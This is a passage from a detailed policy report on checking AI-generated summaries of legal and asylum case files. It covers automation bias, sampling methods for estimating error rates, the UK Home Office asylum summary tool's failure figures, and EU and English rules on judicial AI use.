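These lawyers compare a client's documents with company registers and court databases, interview shareholders, and sometimes visit a site to confirm that the business exists as described. Fourteen complained that the public records are scattered. One explained that a missing database entry could mean either that the fact doesn't exist or that nobody has published it yet. Thirteen said that companies may present even public information selectively. Even a perfect extraction from a selective document would give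 the lawyer a misleading fact.

Most of the lawyers used AI for supporting tasks such as explaining an unfamiliar industry, suggesting search terms, drafting a checklist or summarising a long document. They were much more cautious about relying on it for facts. Fifteen said that even small AI errors are serious because lawyers are legally responsible for any error in a document they sign. Several had seen invented legal references that looked well supported until someone searched for the original.

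Some said that tracing each AI statement back to its source could take longer than doing the work by hand. To check an AI description of a regulation, for example, a lawyer has to find the official text, read the relevant part and compare the two. A lawyer who starts with the official text can skip the comparison. The Los Angeles tool avoids most of this work because it gives the page for every quotation.

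The lawyers similarly asked for a link or dated screenshot for every fact and a way to click through to the full document. One also wanted reliability marks, such as "credibility 99%" for information from an official website. The marks might help people decide where to look first but could discourage them from opening the entries with the highest marks.

Han and colleagues didn't time any of this work, so the complaint about slow checking rests on the impressions of people who do it. Thirteen of the 18 participants had two years' experience or less, and the team recruited through personal contacts. The researchers also worry that if AI takes over the tedious groundwork that teaches young lawyers to recognise a suspicious document, those lawyers may eventually become worse at checking its output.

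### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can take two forms. One clerk accepts the entry "Ms Orme agreed to the fee" without opening the link. Another reads Ms Orme's denial but leaves the entry alone, assuming the tool must have found something else in the file.

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation and other fields long before LLMs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it has many interacting causes, including the system's design, the person's motivation and how an organisation arranges the work. They doubt that making reviewers aware of the bias is enough. This seems right, because a clerk with four minutes per file may know about automation bias and still not have time to open the links.

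Who people think made an error can affect how well they correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that AI had. When the score was too harsh, experts who thought it came from AI gave corrected marks that were 22% further from the right one than those of experts who thought it came from a person. The errors were planted, as in a test of catch rates, but they were errors of judgment about schoolwork, not misread facts.

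By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review research on judges, see no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. Nearly all of this research concerns predictions. In the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, but they would often have made the same decision without it. Access to the scores did not significantly change how often their decisions turned out wrong. In a laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Another study found that such advice influenced judges less over time.

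These findings may not apply to summaries, because a wrong entry in a summary is harder for a judge to reject than a wrong risk score. A judge who sees a defendant in court can form an opinion about the risk of reoffending and disagree with the score, but a judge who hasn't read a 600-page file has no opinion about what is on page 412. A risk score is also clearly somebody's estimate, whereas a list of facts looks like a shorter version of the file.

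An experiment with officials in Colorado is closer to adjudication, though it also didn't test summaries. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the officials who decide unemployment benefit claims have to ask both sides further questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool that reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The official chooses from these topics, and a second model drafts questions for the official to edit.

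In a randomised trial on real past claims, officials worked just as well and just as fast without the AI tool as with it. Both groups' questions were much better than those in the agency's old records, possibly because the trial itself made everyone more careful. The officials rated the tool highly, so an agency that relied on staff satisfaction and a before-and-after comparison would have concluded that the AI had improved the work. The tool may have made different officials' questions more alike, which could be useful where outcomes depend too much on who handles the claim.

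None of these experiments measured how often a judge or an official overlooks an error in an AI summary of a case file. The Los Angeles study comes closest, but its reviewers were students, and the tool gave them recommendations with quotations rather than a prose summary.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows to match, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj's reasons are that AI cannot tell whether its statements are true, that nobody can see how it produced them, and that a lawyer's duty of honesty to the court rules out unchecked claims. Yuvaraj would not expect automatic checks to remove the need for manual checking either, because they may have the same weaknesses, as LLRX's *Like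 Lawyers In Pompeii* explains.

The argument isn't backed by measurements, and Yuvaraj (2025) calls it a hypothesis in a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. A critic in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that no studies of how lawyers spend their time support it. The critic says that lawyers have always had to check junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting with a blank page. People also misstate rulings and rely on summaries when they are tired. A reader replied below the article that an invented case is different from an ordinary mistake, because you can search for a long time before you are sure it doesn't exist. The reader added that checking for what AI leaves out is as much of a burden as checking what it includes.

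That last point explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a file takes three hours to read, the tool produces a list of 25 facts, and checking one source link takes two minutes.

| Way of checking | Time | Wrong entries | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list at sign-off | 5 minutes | Only implausible ones | Only if the gap is obvious |
| Check 5 flagged entries | 10 minutes | Some, if flagged | No |
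| Check all 25 source links | 50 minutes | Most | No |
| Read the file, then the list | 3 hours 10 minutes | Most | Those the reader notices |
| Two independent readers, then a third | Over 6 hours | Nearly all | Most |

Checking every link takes over two hours less than reading the file, so the paradox does not hold for wrong entries, though it does for missing facts. Williams makes the same distinction and argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That is slightly too strong, because a list of unopened documents or unused dates can narrow the search. But no such list guarantees that the reader will find the landlord's letter.

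The evidence fits this split fairly well. The Los Angeles students checked faster and more accurately when someone had already found the right page for them. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with two kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, so they have no separate text to verify. The lawyers who found checking slower than manual work were mostly describing tools that left them to find the source themselves.

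The largest experiment supports considering how long answers take to check when choosing tasks for AI. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The JudgeGPT training made judges use the assistant about four times as much. It also moved them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify.

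Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. These results count against the claim that checking cancels out the benefit, at least for the mix of tasks these judges chose. They are weaker evidence that accuracy held up, because a party who doesn't know that a summary left out a document has no reason to appeal over it, and the experiment didn't measure how often judges caught the tool's mistakes.

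Targeted checking can keep most of the speed, but its accuracy depends on picking the right targets. A reviewer who checks every entry about the default notice will still miss the landlord's letter unless they also search the file for where Ms Orme was living in May. Williams objects that people can't match their effort to the risk without knowing where a tool tends to fail, and few agencies know this about their own tools. Agencies could learn this by planting errors, which would probably cost less than checking everything or discovering the failures on appeal.

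The Home Office's pilot of AI interview summaries saved about 23 minutes per case. That is enough time to check 11 facts at two minutes each, but probably not to reread the whole interview.

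## Checking by sample: the UK asylum interview summaries

An agency that can't reread every interview can reread a few hundred to estimate how often its summaries are wrong. The Home Office has sampled its asylum decisions this way for years, and since April 2026 it has also sampled the AI summaries of asylum interviews. Sampling helps an agency decide whether a tool is good enough to keep and how much checking the other files need. It corrects few errors directly, because most files aren't sampled.

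### Estimating an error rate

A sample represents the rest of the summaries only if it is random, for example if a program draws case numbers so that every summary has the same chance of being picked. If staff pick summaries that colleagues have complained about, the estimate of the error rate will be too high. If they pick short interviews because those are quick to check, it will probably be too low. Checking more summaries chosen the same way doesn't fix either problem.

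An agency can still check difficult files more often, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a tenth of interviews are very long. Staff check 100 of these and find 40 bad summaries, then check 100 of the rest and find 18. In total, 58 of the 200 summaries are bad, or 29%, but long interviews make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the caseload. Weighting each group by its share of the caseload gives an estimate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 18%, or about 20%.

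The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Home Office staff score asylum decisions from 1 (high quality) to 5 (fail) in a system named Calibre. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports the scores for about 3,040 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025. Assessors rated 54% of the decisions satisfactory. In another 40% they found serious errors but thought the outcome was right, and they gave 6% the lowest score, which is mostly reserved for outcomes that are probably wrong. The failure rate is therefore 46% or 6%, depending on whether the middle group is included. The Home Office has proposed calling that group "correct decisions with errors", which would count 94% of the same decisions as correct.

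Chance affects the result too. If a share p of n randomly chosen files fail, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks. For example, 10 failures in 100 checks give an interval of roughly 4% to 16%, and 40 in 400 give 7% to 13%.

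The formula doesn't include the total number of summaries, because the total hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Checking 400 randomly chosen summaries is nearly as informative about a set of 70,000 as about a set of 7,000.

The formula doesn't work when no file fails, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random checks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if 300 summaries all pass, the agency can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If 100,000 summaries are in use, nearly 1,000 could still be bad.

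### Sampling what the software discarded

Lawyers can check for omissions by sampling. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from millions of emails, and software often does the first sort. If lawyers read only the documents the software selected, they learn what share of those are relevant but not what the software missed. They therefore also read a random sample of the discarded documents, a check known as an elusion test. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early US ruling that approved such software, the plan for about three million emails included reading 2,399 random discards, enough to estimate the rate of missed documents to within two percentage points.

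Suppose the software selects 20,000 of 100,000 documents, and 16,000 of those are relevant. Lawyers read 1,000 of the 80,000 discards and find ten relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests the discards contain about 800 relevant documents, so recall is 16,000/16,800, or about 95%. A low rate among the discards doesn't by itself show that recall is high. If the software had found only 200 relevant documents, the same 1% would mean a recall of 20%.

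One way to check AI interview summaries is to sample the answers they leave out. Suppose each of 1,000 interviews has 200 answers and its summary covers 40, leaving 160,000 unused answers in total. Specialists read 600 of these at random and find six with a material fact that is missing from the summary. That is only 1% of the sample, but it amounts to 1.6 missing facts per interview. Even if they found none, the rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three, or 0.8 missing facts per interview. Sampling whole interviews would probably be better, with a specialist listing the material facts in each one before opening the summary.

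### The pilot of 2024

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to turn the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office hasn't publicly named the model, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

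The pilot took place in two asylum offices, which the Home Office chose because they were available. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) gives these numbers.

| | May–June 2024 | September–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60 | 45 |
| Officials without it | 15 | 15 |
| Survey answers from officials with the tool | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%) |

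Over both periods, officials with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95. Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before anyone used it. They removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases without AI.

Officials who had summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. The officials logged their own times, and the Home Office doesn't report assigning them to the groups at random, so differences between the people or their cases may explain part of the gap. The figure also covers only the decision-makers' time, not the time specialists spent checking every summary first.

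The summaries had no source links because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simpler. An official who doubted a date in a summary had to search the transcript for it, which is the kind of slow checking that lawyers complain about. Some officials said the summaries saved little time as a result.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported the 42% as the share who said they got the correct information, which would be a measure of accuracy instead of amount. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

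The 23% that critics often cite probably represents six people. The Home Office excluded the second survey because so few officials answered it, and all four percentages match whole numbers of the 26 people who answered the first: 20, 17, 11 and six. Another 34 officials in the first group didn't reply. The share with doubts could be anywhere from 10%, if all of them were confident, to 67%, if none were, so the survey can't show how common doubts were.

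The 9% figure is stronger evidence, because specialists checked every summary and didn't rely on volunteers. But the Home Office didn't publish how many summaries it was based on, or how many were wrong and how many were incomplete. Someone made a freedom of information request for more information about the evaluation. On 8 June 2026, the Information Commissioner ruled in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold it, because it concerned the formulation of policy and included information given in confidence by others.

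The Home Office called the pilot small and recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout. It also recommended monitoring the tool's accuracy closely in the early stages and evaluating it again afterwards.

### The checks after the national rollout

All asylum caseworkers received the tool from April 2026. Specialists checked every summary in the pilot but now check only a sample. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results, which the Home Office disclosed under a freedom of information request. Between April and July, specialists checked 203 summaries, passing 139 and failing 45. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached this stage failed again.

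The passes and failures add up to 184, and neither Illingworth nor Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains the other 19 summaries. Specialists may have flagged some of them without failing them. If all 45 failures went to the second review, the other 11 of the 56 summaries reviewed there could have come from these 19, which would still leave eight unexplained. The failure rate depends on the outcomes of all 19.

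| How to count | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 all passed | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Leave the 19 out | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| The 19 all failed | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26% to 38% |
| Only failures at the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the simple formula. For 45 of 203, the simple formula gives almost the same interval, 16.5% to 27.9%. The last row is based on the assumption that all 30 summaries came from the original 203, which Open Rights Group also assumes when it reports a rate of 15%.

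These intervals assume that specialists picked the summaries at random and marked them correctly. It isn't clear how they picked them. Of the 56 summaries, 26 did not fail the second review, so specialists must often disagree about what is bad enough to fail, unless the second review uses a different standard. Specialists can also pass a bad summary, which nobody checks again unless someone flags it. If they recognised only 70% of the summaries that should fail, a measured failure rate of 22% would mean a true rate of about 31%.

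#### How much of the output did specialists check?

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking just 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't published the total, so the group estimated 70,000 from an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months. That is probably too high. Eastern Eye's *Whistleblower says asylum system riddled with fraud, 'almost no aspect' works properly* quotes official figures of 115,394 initial decisions in the year to June 2026, or about 38,000 in four months. The rollout also may not have covered all of April, since a minister's written answer to Parliament on 20 April, *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), still described it as due that month. If there were 38,000 summaries, specialists checked about 0.5% of them. Neither total is a count of summaries, since officials may have summaries for cases they haven't decided yet.

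If the sample was random, 203 checks give almost the same interval for the failure rate whether there were 38,000 summaries or 70,000, so the low percentage checked is not a good reason to doubt the estimate. But more than 99% of summaries go without a specialist's check, so nearly all the bad ones reach officials. The sample also gives only a rough failure rate for particular groups. If ten of the 203 interviews were with people from one country and two of those summaries failed, the interval for that country would run from about 6% to 51%. The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants.

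Open Rights Group's own figures come from specialists checking summaries, so the group overstates its case when it writes that the summaries have no quality assurance. A fairer complaint is that these checks measure quality but don't protect most applicants.

#### Seven reports to the inbox

Officials can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If officials received only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 22% failure rate would mean about 2,200 bad ones, and the seven reports would cover roughly 0.3% of them.

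Officials may not notice the errors, or they may notice them, rely on the transcript and carry on with the case without reporting them. Someone with a target to meet has little reason to stop and write an email. The seven reports therefore can't show that the tool works well or prove that officials skip the transcript. An agency that relied only on emailed reports would have missed the problem that 203 checks revealed.

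### Setting 22% beside the pilot's 9%

Electronic Immigration Network quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that both 22% and 15% are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. If the true rate were still 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain about 18 failures, seldom as many as 30 (15%) and almost never 45 (22%).

But the two figures may measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, they failed a summary if it was not useful for getting to know the case or if it scored 2 or below for "consistency", meaning factual agreement with the interview. The later test might fail an accurate summary for being too long or confusing to be useful, even though it would have stayed in the pilot. It might also pass a summary with a missing fact that specialists might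 have removed in the pilot. Nobody outside the Home Office can convert one rate into the other without the original marks.

The cases also differ. The pilot summaries all came from two offices, while the later ones could come from anywhere in the country, with a different mix of nationalities, interviewers and types of claim. The Home Office may have changed the model or its instructions in the meantime. If specialists chose some of the 203 because they looked doubtful, the rate would be higher than for ordinary summaries.

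For these reasons, the figures don't prove that the tool got worse after the rollout, but they are a reason not to treat 9% as its current error rate. Specialists could settle the question by re-marking a random sample of the pilot's summaries, including the ones they removed, with the current form. A failure rate of about 22% would mean that the marking has changed, while about 9% would mean that the newer summaries are worse.

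### A summary can pass with an important fact missing

One of the five criteria on the marking form, relevance, covers whether any key facts are missing. Specialists score it, but as Illingworth points out, a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

Suppose an applicant described two arrests, and the summary accurately reports the first but leaves out the second, during which police beat her. The beating is the fact most likely to decide her claim, but the summary still passes. Everything in it agrees with the interview, so it gets a high score for consistency. It also gives a clear idea of who she is and why she came to Britain, so a specialist may well find it useful as an introduction.

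A specialist who noticed the gap could still decide that the summary wasn't useful, so the 45 failures may include some omissions. But the rule leaves omissions to individual judgment, while a low consistency score is an automatic failure. An official who reads only the summary needs the stricter rule for omissions, because they might spot an inconsistent statement but would have no sign that a second arrest is missing.

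Counting only inaccuracies could greatly understate the failure rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 summaries, 150 have serious inaccuracies and 200 leave out a major fact, including 50 that have both problems. Counting only inaccuracies gives a failure rate of 15%, but 300 summaries, or 30%, have at least one of the problems. Specialists have already scored the summaries for relevance, so the Home Office could improve on its published figure without new checks by publishing how many of the 139 summaries that passed got a low relevance score.

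The applicant would be the best person to notice the missing arrest, but applicants don't get to see the summaries.

### Testing the Home Office's reply

The Home Office tells its critics that the summaries can't do much harm because officials don't rely on them alone. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible for asylum said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that the tool can't decide one (Norris, 2026). The department also cites the pilot, in which it found no effect on the quality of decisions.

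#### Do officials still read everything?

Officials saved the 23 minutes on reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This objection is serious, but a summary could also save time by replacing some rereading. An official may read a transcript in full and return to it later to refresh their memory or find a detail. Officials in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher.

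It also matters whether the decision-maker conducted the interview. In a survey for Tuckett, 73% of 252 officials said their office always or often has the same person interview an applicant and decide the claim. Someone who spent two hours with the applicant might remember a second arrest that the summary left out, especially if they decide the claim soon afterwards. An official who takes over the case from a colleague has no memory of the interview to check the summary against.

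Reading speeds don't show whether officials read the whole transcript, because the Home Office hasn't published the transcripts' average length. At 375 words a page and an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 50-page transcript takes 75 minutes. To finish it in the pilot's average of 49 minutes, an official would have to read about 380 words a minute, which is fast for evidence that may decide whether someone goes back to a country where they could face torture. A 30-page transcript takes 45 minutes at the ordinary speed, so an official could read all of it within the pilot's average.

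The two official claims can both be true only if the time saved comes from rereading and searching. If it comes from the first reading, officials are not reading all the evidence, which the minister said they must do. The department could test this by recording how long officials keep each transcript open and which pages they view, though officials may open a page without reading it.

An official check, which Norris cited in Parliament, covers whether staff have considered all the documents, but it examines the decision, not the summary. An assessor may be able to tell that a refusal letter ignores a medical report. If the letter omits a second arrest that the applicant described in the interview, the assessor has to read the interview to notice. Even then, the assessor may not know that the AI summary caused the omission.

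#### Did the quality of decisions stay the same?

In the pilot, assessors used Calibre to score a sample of decisions made by officials with and without the summary tool. The Home Office reported that similar shares met the standard in both groups, and that none of the reasons for marking decisions down concerned the summary tool. It took this to mean that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

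The main weakness of this result is that officials in the pilot received the summaries only after specialists had removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete. Officials across the country now receive mostly unscreened summaries. If bad summaries cause bad decisions, removing them before the test would hide much of the effect.

The pilot was also too small to rule out moderate harm. Even if assessors had scored all 429 logged cases, and about half in each group had met the standard, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore have made one decision in ten worse without the results clearly showing it. The real uncertainty is larger, because assessors scored only some of the cases, and the Home Office didn't publish how many.

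Calibre scores are not very reliable either. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review technical specialists' quality checks. Tuckett reports that they rated only 28% of the specialists' checks on decisions as satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which covers the pilot, and 38% in the year to October 2025. Technical specialists also checked the AI summaries in the pilot. They may have done this better than their usual work, but the ratings are a reason not to assume they found every error.

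The Home Office interviewed 11 officials after the second part of the pilot, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decision. But people often don't notice when the first account they read affects how they understand the next one, so asking them is a poor test of influence. A better test would give officials the same transcript with different summaries, one of them missing a material fact, and compare their decisions.

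### What the inspectors found

The inspectorate examined asylum casework between June and December 2025, before the summaries went into national use. Only six of the 252 officials in its survey had used the summarisation tool. The report, published in June 2026, therefore can't show how well the tool works now. It describes the use of AI in asylum casework as "in its infancy".

When WIRED asked about the Home Office's AI in October 2026, the inspectorate pointed to its finding that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). People could easily apply that remark to the wrong tool. In Tuckett's report, it is about Asylum Policy Search, a separate tool that finds and summarises information about applicants' home countries. The inspectors also found that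 some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews without permission, and managers said they had dealt with those cases.

The findings on working conditions are more relevant to the summaries. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when no main asylum office was meeting its quality target. In the survey, 84% of officials said that senior managers put quantity first, and 70% wanted to leave within a year. The Home Office relies on officials to read the whole transcript carefully as a safeguard. These conditions make that harder, and an official who is behind on a target has a strong reason to trust the summary instead.

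The inspectors also looked at 102 case files and found interviews in which officials had not properly explored material facts or had asked applicants to keep their answers short. A summary of such an interview would leave out anything the applicant had no chance to say. A specialist comparing the summary with the transcript would find no error, because the transcript lacks the same information. Even a tool with a failure rate of zero could therefore produce an incomplete account.

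The inspectors calculated in their report that 54% of decisions had met the quality standard in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62% for the same period. With about 3,040 decisions, chance accounts for about two percentage points either way, far less than the eight-point gap. The inspectors couldn't reconcile the figures and suspected poor data. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement caused by poor data.

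Small samples can be useful when the problem is large. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team reviewed 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. If the team chose the 47 at random, the share of all 348 with too little evidence was probably between about 65% and 88%. Even 65% would be alarming, so the team didn't need to check hundreds more before acting. The inspectors cautioned that this was a single limited exercise.

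### Since the disclosure

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both AI tools and commission an independent audit. The group says no audit is planned. It also commissioned the barristers' opinion that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful. Bot Mutiny reports that the group told WIRED in October 2026 that the inspectorate had asked it for more information while choosing its topics for the following year. The inspectorate wouldn't confirm which topics it was considering.

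Checks on the policy search tool seem to have weakened. In an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that experts were continuing to test the tool after its introduction. By August 2026 the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. Past results are a poor guide to later performance if the model or the country information changes, so an agency needs to keep sampling for as long as it uses such a tool.

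Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. On these figures, the 23 minutes saved in the pilot have not yet produced a visible gain for the system as a whole. The figures don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down. There may have been fewer cases to decide, since the number awaiting a decision had already fallen below 50,000 in November 2025, and high staff turnover could also have contributed.

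The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. Specialists would need to check about 1,650 randomly chosen summaries to measure a failure rate of around 22% to within two percentage points. At an hour each, that would take 1,650 hours. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 38,000 cases, it saves about 14,600 hours in four months, so checking this sample, which is eight times as large as the last one, would use about a ninth of the time saved.

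## What the rules require and what the parties may see

Specialists check so few of the Home Office's AI summaries that nearly every asylum applicant depends on the official deciding the claim to notice a mistake. Whether the law requires more than this depends on the country and the tool. The table compares four sets of rules adopted by late 2026.

| Rules | What AI may do with the case file | Who checks | Are the parties told? | Record of use |
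|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk tools from December 2027 | Summarise and draft, with safeguards | People whom the court or agency assigns | Yes, if the tool helps to make a decision about a person | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| England and Wales, judicial guidance | Summarise, but legal analysis is not recommended | The judge, who must also read the underlying documents | Not generally | No requirement |
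| US federal courts, interim guidance | Assist, but not decide cases | The person using the tool | Users should consider it | No requirement in the courts' public account |
| Brazil, binding resolution | Help to write rulings; tools that assess evidence are high-risk | The judge | The judge chooses | Automatic entry in the court's own system |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on tools it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that can count as high-risk. One entry covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Others cover the examination of asylum claims and decisions about public benefits.

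These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A tool already in use on the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

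Article 6(3) exempts a tool from these duties, even if its use is on the list, when the tool doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. This can be because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically.

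The main question for fact extraction is whether summarising evidence counts as preparation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its web page of examples, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, give these answers.

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or part of one | High-risk |
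| Identifies discrepancies that bear on an asylum applicant's credibility | High-risk |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Writes a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt, as preparation |
| Extracts the relevant facts from court claims and groups similar cases, but nothing more | Could be exempt, as preparation |
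| Builds a chronology from the evidence, with references, for a judge | Outside the entry on justice |
| Transcribes court hearings | Outside the entry on justice |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments in a hearing transcript | "Could be different" from transcription alone |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt, as an improvement to finished work |

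According to Legal 500, the Commission had still not adopted the guidelines as of 20 November 2026. The guidelines also don't state plainly whether a summary of the evidence in a court case is exempt. A neutral summary probably is, by analogy with asylum interviews, but the passage on hearing transcripts suggests that a tool that picks out the key arguments is not.

The Commission looks at the whole system, so a program that extracts facts, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the ruling is high-risk, even if extraction alone would be exempt. The Los Angeles Default Assistant would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe, since it recommends whether each legal requirement is satisfied. Keeping a person in charge wouldn't change that, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk tools.

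The treatment of transcription is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it classifies tools by what they are for, and a transcription tool isn't meant to interpret anything. A tool that turns the question "Do I need to have an attorney here?" into a request for an attorney therefore falls outside the entry on justice.

#### What an exempt tool avoids

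A high-risk tool must keep automatic logs, and a court or agency that uses one to help decide about people must tell them so. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can also ask what part the tool played. None of these duties applies to a summarising tool that is exempt. Its provider must still document why it qualifies for the exemption and register it, but the entries for asylum tools go in a non-public section of the register.

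The human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* wouldn't apply to an exempt tool either. They require the provider of a high-risk tool to enable overseers to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the tool. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch or require anyone to measure it.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though it can waive this requirement for asylum and policing. No such rule covers summaries, although leaving an arrest out of the summary of an asylum interview can matter as much as a false face match.

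Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal properly with over-reliance caused by a tool's design or the setting in which people use it. The Act also gives the court or agency duties, including choosing competent overseers and supporting them, so a regulator could treat an impossible workload as a failure of oversight, though this would be hard to prove.

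### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, provided judges take care that the summary is accurate. It doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis. It also has the clearest rule on reading in any of these systems: "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

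A judge who follows that rule has a real chance of finding the landlord's letter in the Orme file. The summary then saves time mainly as a guide to the documents or a reminder of them.

In October 2026 the senior judges issued the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and AI must not displace "judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A single steering group now oversees the development, testing and use of AI tools. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), AI pilots range from document summaries to transcription, and the 2025 guidance remains in place.

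Sir Colin Birss, the judge responsible for AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This test is sensible for a paragraph about familiar law, but a judge can apply it to a summary of a case file only after reading the file.

The guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that a judge used a summary. Similarly, parties don't usually see a law clerk's memo.

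#### Copilot in the immigration tribunal

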